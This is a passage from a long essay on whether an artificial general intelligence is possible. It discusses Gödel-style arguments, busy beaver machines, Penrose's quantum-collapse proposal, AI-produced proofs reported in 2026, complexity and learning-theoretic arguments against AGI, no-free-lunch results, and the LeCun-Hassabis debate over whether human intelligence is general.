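| 135 | odd | 10 |
| 202 | even | 12 |
| 303 | odd | 11 |

This is the arithmetic behind Antihydra, a six-state Turing machine whose full table is in BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*. A contributor, mxdys, first reported its unusual behaviour in June 2024. If odd and even numbers were equally likely and came up at random, the counter would rise by an average of half a point per step. From a counter of *c*, the chance of ever stopping would be about 0.618 to the power *c* + 1, which is only 0.3 per cent after the ten steps above. So the program very likely never stops. But the numbers are not random, and a proof seems beyond every known technique, according to Brubaker's *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra*. In late November 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*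 still listed the problem as unsolved.

Antihydra shows how little support there is for the claim that people can settle every such question, though it does not prove that people are algorithms, since someone may still solve it. In 2006, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues argued for a similar claim using the "busy beaver" numbers. For each number of states, the busy beaver number is the largest number of steps that a two-symbol Turing machine with that many states can take before stopping, when started on a blank tape. No algorithm can compute all of these numbers. Bringsjord and his colleagues assumed that if people can find the number for one size, they will eventually find it for the next, and concluded that people can do what no algorithm can.

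People settled the five-state case in 2024, at 47,176,870 steps. The six-state case requires someone to settle Antihydra, and much larger cases face a more serious obstacle. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon pointed to a 230-state machine that stops if and only if ZFC, the standard axiom system for set theory, is inconsistent. Anyone who knew the busy beaver number for 230 states could in principle run this machine for that many steps and learn whether ZFC is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot establish that busy beaver number either. Mathematicians would have to adopt new axioms and find grounds for trusting them, and nothing guarantees that they could keep doing this forever.

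### Quantum collapse in neurons

If people really did surpass every algorithm, something in the brain would have to make this possible. Penrose looked for it in the part of quantum theory that he considers unfinished. A quantum object can be in a superposition, a blend of two states such as being here and being there. When someone measures it, only one state is found, and the standard theory treats the outcome as random. Penrose proposes that superpositions also collapse without measurement, because of gravity, after a time of roughly

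τ ≈ ħ / *E*

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and *E* is a gravitational energy that grows with the mass involved and with the distance between its two positions. He also conjectures that no algorithm can compute the outcome.

Hameroff, an anaesthetist, suggested that this happens in the proteins that make up the microtubules inside neurons. In the original proposal, many proteins stay in superposition together for about 25 milliseconds and then collapse in a moment of consciousness. That interval matches a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second.

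The main physical objection is decoherence, in which contact with surrounding molecules destroys a superposition for practical purposes. This happens quickly in a warm, wet brain. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, some 250 billion times shorter than the proposal requires. For a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing, he got about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

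Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had assumed a much wider separation between the two states than their theory requires. They calculated that the superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still 250 to 2,500 times too short, but they suggested that ordered water around the microtubules might shield them long enough. Hameroff and Penrose later proposed much faster collapses, with the slower brain rhythms arising as beats between rapid vibrations. By Penrose's formula, a faster collapse needs a larger *E*, so more protein has to be in superposition at once.

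Experiments have not settled the matter. In 2022 physicists using data from the Gran Sasso underground laboratory in Italy reported that the microtubule proposal is highly implausible if it relies on the simplest theory of gravitational collapse, which predicts faint radiation that nobody has detected. Penrose's own version of the theory does not predict that radiation. In 2024 researchers in the United States found that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. This suggests that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia, but it is not evidence that they hold superpositions.

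Penrose needs more than long-lasting superpositions. A Turing machine with random numbers can simulate ordinary quantum processes, if slowly, so he needs their collapse to be uncomputable. He also needs the brain to turn this uncomputable process into correct mathematics. No experiment supports either idea. Penrose's main reason for expecting uncomputable physics in the brain is the argument from Gödel's theorem, so the proposal cannot support that argument.

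### The proofs of 2026

Apart from the logic, Penrose's view that mathematical insight is not algorithmic encourages the expectation that computers will struggle with problems that need a really new idea. In 2026, computers solved several of the most famous problems of this kind.

On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version checked in Lean. The conjecture implies that, for a large class of optimisation problems, no practical algorithm can approximate the best solution even slightly better than a standard method does, unless many other hard problems turn out to be easy. The proof was one of 372 results released that day, according to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper horribly written, but said that the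 proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and that mathematicians had a lot to learn from "the aliens".

Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how closely the distribution of prime numbers follows a simple estimate. The Lean version of the proof is 17.4 million lines long. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, which is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem and had been open since the late 1970s.

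Anyone would credit a person with mathematical insight for producing a construction that a longtime specialist called completely new. So the claim that machines lack such insight is no longer tenable if insight is judged by performance. The number theorist Maksym Radziwill told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not answer the question "why?", which he considers the object of mathematics. His complaint is reasonable, since a proof that nobody can follow teaches people little, but it concerns explanation and does not change the fact that machines found the proofs.

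None of this affects Lucas's formal argument. In 1961 Lucas granted that machines might far outperform people in nearly every respect, and claimed only that each machine has a Gödel sentence it cannot produce as true. That claim never concerned the Riemann hypothesis or any other particular theorem. A proof checked in Lean is a proof in a formal system, and Gödel's theorem does not stop a machine from finding such proofs. Nearly everything human mathematicians publish can be derived from the axioms of ZFC, so even if people had the extra ability Lucas claims for them, mathematicians would hardly ever need it in their work.

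## Two arguments that such a machine could not be built

Lucas and Penrose argued that no algorithm could do everything a human mind does. Two more recent arguments don't depend on that claim. Both accept that people are wholly physical, and the second also accepts that thinking is computation, but both conclude that nobody could build such a machine, or at least not in any realistic amount of time.

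### Complex systems and missing models

Landgrebe and Smith set out the first argument in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and defended it in a second edition in 2025 and an essay in October 2026. Landgrebe runs an AI software company and has degrees in medicine and biochemistry, and Smith is a philosopher, as Simon (2023) explains in a review of the book. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

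1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms carry out mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
4. So no computer program can reproduce human intelligence.

Faster computers would not help, because the missing thing is the model.

"Complex" is a technical term here. Its opposite is a "logic system", such as a simple engineered device whose behaviour people can predict from equations. The book lists seven features of complex systems, including parts and boundaries that change over time, energy flowing in from outside, and chaotic behaviour. The 2026 essay most emphasises another of the seven, non-ergodicity.

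### Ergodic and non-ergodic processes

In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at a great many cases at once. Someone who rolls a fair die all day will average about 3.5, and so will a large crowd of people who roll once each. In symbols, let *x* be the starting state, let *T* move the system on by one step, let *f* be the quantity of interest, and let E[*f*] be its average over all possible states. Then, as *n* grows,

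(1/*n*) × [*f*(*x*) + *f*(*Tx*) + … + *f*(*T*ⁿ⁻¹*x*)] → E[*f*]

Strictly, this is a consequence of ergodicity, as the mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931. A system is ergodic if its possible states cannot be divided into two or more separate regions, each with nonzero probability, that the system never leaves once inside.

A bag of trick coins, half with two heads and half with two tails, fails this test. If many people each draw a coin and toss it, about half get heads. But one person who draws a coin and tosses it repeatedly gets heads every time or never.

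Landgrebe and Smith borrow another example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player wins about as often as she loses, and a win and a loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, for each round, so she loses about 5 per cent a round. Here is what happens to people who start with $100:

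| Rounds | Average wealth | Median wealth | Share of players ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90 | 25% |
| 20 | $265 | $35 | 25% |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 | 14% |

A few very lucky players hold nearly all the money, and they pull up the average while almost everyone else goes broke.

The gamble is non-ergodic, but it is easy to model, since a little arithmetic produces the whole table. It even becomes ergodic if we track the logarithm of each round's growth factor instead of wealth. The average is then about −0.053 a round, both for the crowd and for one player over a long time. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is simple and say that real complex systems lack its regularity. They may be right, but non-ergodicity alone is then not enough to put a process beyond mathematics, and their argument has to depend largely on the other features of complex systems.

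### What a learning program can promise

The essay connects ergodicity to AI through the way programs learn from data. A learning program adjusts itself until it makes few errors on its training examples. Its error rate when tested on further examples from the same source predicts its future error rate well, provided that the same kinds of cases keep occurring with the same probabilities. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition because people and their surroundings keep changing, so excellent results in training and testing guarantee nothing about later performance.

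They are right that there is no guarantee, but a program can do well without one, and it can also learn to handle some non-ergodic processes. A program trained on thousands of coins from the trick bag could learn that each coin lands the same way every time. It could then predict all of a new coin's later tosses from the first one, although the long-run average for the whole bag would be useless for this.

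Landgrebe and Smith make a similar reply to people who cite the universal approximation theorems, according to which a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. The theorems do not imply that training will find the right network. The theorems also apply to a fixed function, and Landgrebe and Smith doubt that human behaviour is one. Both points are fair, but they don't show that training will fail.

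### Their answer to the argument from physics

Landgrebe and Smith answer that Deutsch's argument assumes someone already has the equations and the starting state. For a brain, that would mean the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, plus the surroundings with which they constantly exchange energy and information. Nobody has such a model or could take the measurements. Landgrebe and Smith do not claim that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had the equations and the starting state.

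They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single path of a non-ergodic system and would not predict what happens in an open environment.

The point about measurement is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle. It is much weaker against the emulations researchers discuss, which use simplified neurons, and it does not apply to machines that don't copy a brain. The point about prediction seems to concern the wrong ability, since people are intelligent even though their brains cannot predict an open environment either.

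### Simon on coping and emulation

Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, distinguishes two arguments that such a machine could not be built. Both start from the premise that some complex systems have no adequate model, meaning one accurate enough for someone to build or imitate the system for a given purpose.

The coping argument adds two premises:

- People cope.
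- If brains were computers, people could cope only by having adequate models of some of the complex systems around them.

It follows that brains are not computers. The emulation argument reaches the same conclusion from three other premises:

- Brains are themselves complex systems of this kind.
- Without an adequate model, nobody can emulate a brain closely enough.
- If nobody can emulate brains closely enough, then brains are not computers.

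Simon worded the coping argument himself, and the two men he was answering have disowned it. It is still useful because their 2026 essay does claim that people respond well to complex surroundings that nobody can model.

Simon replies that "cope" has two meanings. It could mean doing as well as someone who had adequate models of the weather, the stock market and other people. Nobody copes that well, since people pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella, lose their savings on shares and accidentally offend their friends. It could also mean muddling through, as people do, but that seems to rely on rules of thumb, which a computer can follow without a perfect model of anything.

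Simon answers the emulation argument with much the same distinction that answered the double pendulum. Chaos may prevent anyone from copying a particular brain exactly, but building an intelligence of the same general type doesn't require an exact copy. He adds that nobody could exactly copy an artificial neural network either without knowing all its internal settings, because a slightly stronger link between two units can change one decision and everything that follows. Those networks are certainly computational, so a brain could be computational too even if it can't be copied exactly.

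He compares AGI to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that places beats on a coarse grid and so cannot reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer. But Pete Rock and the Wu-Tang Clan made music with it, and it would be odd to deny that the result was music because no human drummer sounds quite like that.

Simon grants the shared premise for the sake of argument but rejects the book's quickest proof of it. According to that proof, a computer is a logic system, so a program running on it can only model a logic system. Simon thinks this confuses a physical mock-up with a mathematical model. He also points to the Game of Life, in which a few simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off. The rules are exact, but you generally have to run the program to find out what a pattern will do.

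### Rapaport on two kinds of "cannot"

In the book, Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and claim that it is mathematically impossible. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that they have not proved this. He distinguishes the claim that no *known* mathematical method can model complex systems from the stronger claim that no method ever *could*. Establishing the stronger claim would take something like the proof that no program can solve the halting problem, and Rapaport finds no such proof in the book. Its evidence is mostly reviews of existing methods and their shortcomings, which support only the weaker claim.

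Landgrebe and Smith expect mathematicians to discover new types of model, but think modelling complex systems would require a bigger advance than the invention of calculus. They cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such an advance. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and says our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

He also doubts that AGI needs such a good model. A self-driving car has to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers do, but it doesn't need a mathematical proof of safety. Likewise, people vary greatly in intelligence, and a machine only has to fall within the human range. Leaving out detail may even help, since a balloonist who tracked every atom of gas would be a worse pilot. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued that anyone who tried to take in every detail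 of the world would be too overwhelmed to act.

Rapaport thinks his opponents demand a perfect emulation, but they deny this. They say that science can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes. But a partial model may be good enough for many purposes, and they need to show that it is never good enough for building such a machine. Rapaport compares their argument to proving that no ladder could reach the moon, when people got there by rocket.

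### Brains face the same changing world

Landgrebe and Smith's argument may also rule out human intelligence. They accept that the human brain can respond well to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. But a brain is a finite physical object that can draw only on its own experience and what evolution built into it, all of which comes from the past. When the world changes, nothing guarantees that a brain will respond well, and often it doesn't. If the lack of a guarantee meant that a learning machine could not be intelligent, people could not be intelligent either.

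They could answer that brains do not work by fitting models to past data, and that people cope because they are complex systems themselves. But they would then have to explain how complexity helps, since, as Simon remarks, a hurricane is also complex and chaotic but doesn't survive for long.

The argument also depends on what counts as a model. If a model is a set of equations that somebody has written down and understands, nobody has one for human conversation, but a learned system doesn't need one. No linguist could write out all of English as equations, yet language models write grammatical English after training has adjusted billions of numbers to fit examples. Landgrebe and Smith count language models as "implicit" models and grant that they get syntax mostly right.

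On this wider meaning, the third step of Landgrebe and Smith's argument becomes a prediction that training will never produce a good enough implicit model. They expect machines to fail on sequences of words or symbols that are not in their training material. The mathematical proofs of 2026 count heavily against this, because a machine could not have copied a construction that was new to the specialists. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, while a negotiation or a family argument does not. That reply would be reasonable, but experiments would have to test it. They make a similar claim about practical skills that people use without conscious thought, because they believe nobody could ever supply the training data for them.

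### The AI-by-Learning problem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thinking is computation but argue that learning to imitate it would take far too long. They cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor's point that something can be possible in principle, as flying pigs are, without being of any practical use.

They claim that the learning problem is intractable. A problem is tractable if the time and memory needed to solve it grow only moderately with its size *n*, for example in proportion to *n*². When *n* is 100, *n*² is 10,000, but a method that needed 2ⁿ steps would need about 10³⁰. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would take some 40,000 years to finish them.

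They imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something that a person might do in it. Strings of 0s and 1s represent both, and *n* is the length of the string for a situation. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of human-like ones in situation *s*. Ingenia can draw examples freely, and has to find a program *A*, no longer than a given limit *K*, such that

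probability that *A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction on the right is the score for guessing at random. If 4 out of 16 possible behaviours would be human-like, guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time, and Ingenia's program has to beat that by a margin ε. The margin can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than every fixed power of *n*. A margin of 1/*n*² would be enough, which is one in a million when *n* is 1,000. Ingenia's method also doesn't have to work every time, and its probability of success can be just as small.

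Ingenia has other advantages over real engineers. The examples contain no errors or bias, Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and a suitable program certainly exists. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore reason that if Ingenia's problem is intractable, the one real engineers face must be at least as hard.

### Telling a perfect rule from noise

Their proof uses a second problem, which they call Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of *n* bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. One of two things is true of it:

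- **Perfect:** some fast program, at most *k* bits long, gets every label right.
- **Chance:** no program of at most *k* bits, however slow, is right noticeably more than half the time.

The task is to say which. "Noticeably" means by more than 1 in 2 to the power *n*ᵃ, where *a* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If *a* is ½, the threshold is about one in a thousand when *n* is 100 and one in a million when *n* is 400.

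The two cases are very different but hard to tell apart, partly because something that follows an exact rule can still look like noise, as an encrypted message does to anyone without the key. Someone could search for the rule by trying every program of up to *k* bits, but the number of programs doubles with each extra bit.

The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and a fast method for any NP-hard problem would yield fast methods for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

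### From one problem to the other

Suppose Ingenia did have a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Someone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set *K* equal to *k*. Random guessing now succeeds half the time.
2. Run Ingenia's method on examples from the source to get a program.
3. Test the program on fresh examples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
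5. If the best program is clearly right more than half the time, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

For example, suppose that whenever a perfect rule exists, each run of Ingenia's method has a one in ten chance of finding a program that is right 55 per cent of the time. The probability that 50 runs all fail is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. Testing each program on 10,000 fresh examples would measure its accuracy with a standard error of about half a percentage point, which is small enough to distinguish 55 per cent from 50 clearly. In the chance case, no program that the method could produce would do noticeably better than 50 per cent.

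So a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also be a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. If Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast method, then neither does AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem.

They conclude from the theorem that any AI system engineers produce in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human-like in casual tests but is wrong in an enormous number of situations. They argue that building the mind one ability at a time won't help. If engineers could model each ability quickly and fit the models together quickly, they would have a fast method for building the whole mind, which the theorem rules out.

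### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, points out that Ingenia's examples in the proof start out as examples of human behaviour, but step 1 of the reduction gives Ingenia's method strings and labels from any source. A method that learned human behaviour very well might do very badly on those, and its failure would not be evidence about whether it could learn human behaviour.

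Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. For instance, a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes people look at have edges, surfaces and objects. A learning method can use such regularities. The proof holds if "AI-by-Learning" means learning to match *any* source of examples, but then it shows only that some things are unlearnable, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

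Guerzhoy's neatest argument is to replace "human-like AI" in the proof with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a collection of labelled photographs. Every step of the proof still applies, so learning to recognise these images should be intractable, but computers learned to do it years ago.

It is also hard to justify calling one particular target intractable, because in complexity theory a problem is hard when no single fast method handles every case of it. For one fixed target, a fast method always exists, which is to print the right program. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a right program for human behaviour exists. Nobody knows what that program is, but their theorem does not measure that kind of ignorance. The blog post *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the more general point that people can solve some cases of an intractable problem by spotting a regularity, accepting an approximation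 or avoiding the problem altogether.

Centaur, the model of human choices, looked human-like until other researchers tested it harder, as van Rooij and colleagues would predict. But it also predicted the choices of new people better than chance, so at least some human behaviour is learnable by the theorem's own low standard. This does not refute the theorem, because the experiments were simple and the theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex. The theorem does not specify how complex they must be before learning becomes infeasible.

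The formal problem also gives a program credit only for doing something that a person might do, so it gets none for finding a better move than any person would. The argument for AGI requires answers, plans and decisions as good as a person's, but they need not be human-like.

### Could someone repair the proof?

A defender of the theorem might say that human behaviour is close to arbitrary after all, because people with pencil and paper can carry out any algorithm. Some of these algorithms scramble their inputs so thoroughly that nobody could work out the rule from examples.

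Guerzhoy doubts this would work. People have limited working memory, so they write down intermediate steps, and a learner that sees the steps has an easier task. For example, column addition is much easier to learn from worked sums with the carries marked than from answers alone. If the training data also includes computer code for the algorithms people use, the learner may hardly need the examples. Some human activities are impossible for any learner to predict, such as encrypting a message with a secret random key, but nobody would say a machine lacked general intelligence because it couldn't guess the key.

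Guerzhoy's larger point is about inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. No method is best for every problem, but one with a suitable bias can do very well on a particular kind. Networks designed for images, for example, learn quickly from photographs because their structure suits that kind of data. A proof that no method can learn human behaviour would have to define that behaviour exactly in mathematical terms and rule out every bias that might suit it. He does not claim to have proved that AGI is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown it is inevitable.

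His reply later appeared in the same journal as the original paper. Guerzhoy (2026) says more briefly in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that the proof shows some functions are unlearnable under standard assumptions, and that human-level language may or may not be among them.

Also in 2026, van Rooij and Guest restated their position for psychologists in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that engineers make AI systems in hours, months or years rather than millennia, so existing systems cannot realistically have people's general abilities. The conclusion follows only if human abilities in particular take that long to learn, which Guerzhoy disputes.

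The article also warns psychologists against treating AI systems as theories of the mind. In a Radboud University news item, the researchers compare such systems to tide tables, which predicted high and low water long before anyone knew what caused the tides. Like the complaint about Centaur, this is a good point about explanation, but it is not evidence against a machine's performance.

### Evolution and children

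In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. If people are physical, then a physical process produced beings with human-level language. If producing such beings is intractable, then either the usual assumption about NP is false or human beings are the result of an almost unimaginably unlikely accident. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt the assumption about NP.

This is effective against the claim that every route to a human-level mind is intractable. It is less effective against the Ingenia theorem, because evolution did not have to match a set of behaviours specified in advance.

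Children are a closer comparison. A child grows up among people and, within about twenty years, behaves much as they do. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thinking is computation and allow Ingenia to use any learning method. If no fast method could learn human behaviour, it is hard to explain how children learn it.

They could reply that children are born with much of the answer. That is probably true, but it means that children have the right inductive bias, and the theorem does not show that a machine couldn't have it too. Engineers would still have to find that bias. Guerzhoy grants that they may never do so, but he knows of no proof that they can't.

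## Whether human intelligence is general

Premise 4 says that humans are generally intelligent. If a person is an algorithm, whatever mathematicians have proved about all algorithms is also true of her. She can't answer every halting question, for example, so "general" cannot mean "able to do anything". Results about learning and memory show that it must mean a good deal less. An inductive bias that helps a child learn from the people around her would mislead her about other kinds of data.

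### Guessing about the fourth mushroom

Suppose the mushrooms in a forest are either red or brown and either spotted or plain, which makes four kinds. Each kind is safe (S) or poisonous (P), so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible forests. Two foragers know whether three of the kinds are safe and have to guess about the fourth. One assumes it is like most of the others, and the other forager assumes the opposite.

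| Three known kinds | Majority guess | Contrarian guess | Right if the fourth is S | Right if the fourth is P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S S S | S | P | majority | contrarian |
| S S P | S | P | majority | contrarian |
| S P S | S | P | majority | contrarian |
| P S S | S | P | majority | contrarian |
| S P P | P | S | contrarian | majority |
| P S P | P | S | contrarian | majority |
| P P S | P | S | contrarian | majority |
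| P P P | P | S | contrarian | majority |

Each row covers two forests, and each forager is right in one of them, so each forager is right in exactly 8 of the 16 forests. Someone who always says "safe" is also right in 8, because any fixed rule gives one guess per row. This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems.

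*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a general version by the same kind of counting. If there are *n* possible inputs and *k* possible labels, and the learner has seen *m* of the inputs, then *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ labellings fit the data. For any unseen input, equal numbers of these labellings give each of the *k* answers. In the mushroom example, two labellings fit, one for each answer.

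David Wolpert, who published the theorem in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object that this average gives every labelling equal weight, which amounts to assuming that the known mushrooms reveal nothing about the unknown one. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, so every method does equally badly there. They defend the weaker conclusion that any method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. A learner therefore needs a bias, and any bias will be wrong in some situations.

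### Where a bias could come from

People easily overlook their own biases because other people share them. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of an unknown rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8, and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0. But about 288 quintillion rules fit those three facts, and equal numbers of them give each possible answer for 0. One of them computes *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) and keeps the remainder after division by 19, which turns 0 into 9.

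A learner could pick a bias that worked on earlier problems, but picking it is also learning, so the same theorem applies. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy version of evolution, in which each creature in an infinite population is born with a random rule. One number comes up each day, and a creature survives only if its rule leaves that number unchanged. After 4, 8 and 11 have come up, all the survivors handle those three correctly, but when a new number comes up on the fourth day, only 1 in 19 of them survives, the same proportion as on the first day. Selection produces creatures that can cope with new numbers only if the original population already favoured some rules over others.

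The paper suggests that nature did favour some, because molecules fall into simple computing arrangements more often than complicated ones. A method that prefers simple rules can learn an extremely broad range of patterns. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, treats every program as a possible explanation of the data and halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of length. Suppose a program 100 bits long perfectly predicts an endless string of 0s and 1s. Its starting weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the method gives any stretch of that string a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Each time the method gives the correct next digit a probability of one half or less, the probability of the whole stretch falls by at least half, which can happen at most 100 times, however long the string is.

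So the theorem does not imply that every learner must be narrow. But no algorithm can carry out Solomonoff induction, because that would require solving the halting problem.

### A pattern that contradicts the learner

Algorithms that only approximate Solomonoff induction must miss some patterns, as Putnam showed in 1963. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose an algorithm reads a string of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for each possible next digit. We can build a string by running the algorithm at every step and writing down the digit it considers less likely, or 0 if there is a tie. The resulting string follows an exact rule, yet the algorithm never gives the correct next digit a probability above one half.

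If a person is an algorithm, there is some string of this kind that they could never learn to predict, even if they lived forever. They are unlikely to encounter such a string in daily life, because producing it requires running a copy of them and contradicting each prediction the copy makes.

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, shows that such failures are typical. Even when both the learner and the source of the data follow algorithms, the strings that a learner eventually predicts correctly are, in a precise technical sense, far rarer than those it never learns to predict. He quotes Putnam's conclusion that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine". For any machine, someone can build another that learns everything the first one can and also a pattern that the first one cannot.

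### What a brain can store

A string of *n* bits can take 2ⁿ forms. A yes/no function gives one answer for each form, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. With *n* = 2, there are 16. Storing an arbitrary function takes 2ⁿ bits, one for each answer, because fewer bits could not distinguish all the functions.

Suppose a brain stores 10¹⁵ bits, or one for each synapse at the top of Carlsmith's range. It could store an arbitrary function when *n* is 49, which takes about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, but not when *n* is 50, which takes about 1.13 × 10¹⁵. Fifty bits can encode a picture of five by ten squares, each black or white. If someone sorted all such pictures into two piles at random, no brain with this capacity could remember which pile each one was in.

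Larger memories hardly help, as the storage figures from Zanichelli and colleagues show:

| Memory | Size in bits | Smallest *n* that is too large |
|---|---|---|
| Brain with one bit per synapse | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| Simulation of a brain with simplified neurons | 1 to 2 × 10¹⁶ | 54 or 55 |
| Images of a whole brain's wiring | 1.6 × 10²² | 74 |

This limit applies to every physical memory, so it does not distinguish people from machines. It also excludes very little that anyone would want to learn, because nearly all of these functions are noise, with no rule much shorter than the full list of answers. A useful rule such as "more black squares than white" can be stated in five words, whatever the size of the picture.

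### The dispute of December 2025

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised. His example was chess, which he said people are bad at because they can't remember enough possible lines of play. Sullivan, in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, quotes him as saying that people are general only "in all of the problems that we can imagine", and that there are many problems we can't imagine.

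Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every computable environment. Hassabis accepted that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree, but said that the architecture of a general system is, in theory, "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He described both human brains and the large AI models of the day as approximate Turing machines. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

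Elon Musk posted "Demis is right". LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely about words, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*. He granted that a brain is a universal machine in theory, but said it is very inefficient at most computations and can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

LeCun and three colleagues expanded on this in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that calling humans general is circular, because people define generality by what humans can do and then treat humans as the model of it. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but they say he isn't good at chess compared with a computer. They add that many animals do things that people can't do well, such as navigating by echoes. In their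 view, people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. They would replace AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which emphasises how fast a system learns useful tasks.

### The chip in a washing machine

Universality in Turing's sense is too common to explain what is special about people. The programmable chip in a washing machine has it too, if someone supplies enough memory. With the right program, the chip could play chess, or simulate a person if premise 1 is true. But someone has to write and load that program, whereas people often work out for themselves what to do.

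Hassabis claims that a brain can *learn* anything computable, which is a much stronger claim than that it can run any program. If "learning" means finding the pattern from data, Putnam's argument refutes the claim, because no single algorithm can do that for every computable pattern, even with unlimited time and memory. Hassabis could instead mean that a brain can carry out any computable rule once someone explains it. That is true, given enough paper, but the chip can do the same.

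His point about inventions is more persuasive. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt extremely well, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. Our ancestors did not survive by designing aircraft or proving theorems. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that such work combines older abilities, such as planning and spatial reasoning. But if evolved abilities can combine to produce algebra and jet engines, their range is already very wide.

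A learner can lose at chess and still be general, because generality concerns how many different things it can learn, while a chess match measures how well each player plays one game. Carlsen also learned to speak, read and tie his shoes, and a chess program that beats him can do none of these. Goldfeder and colleagues also remark that writing a program to beat Carlsen is not particularly difficult nowadays. But humans wrote the first such programs, having found a way around their own poor memory for chess positions.

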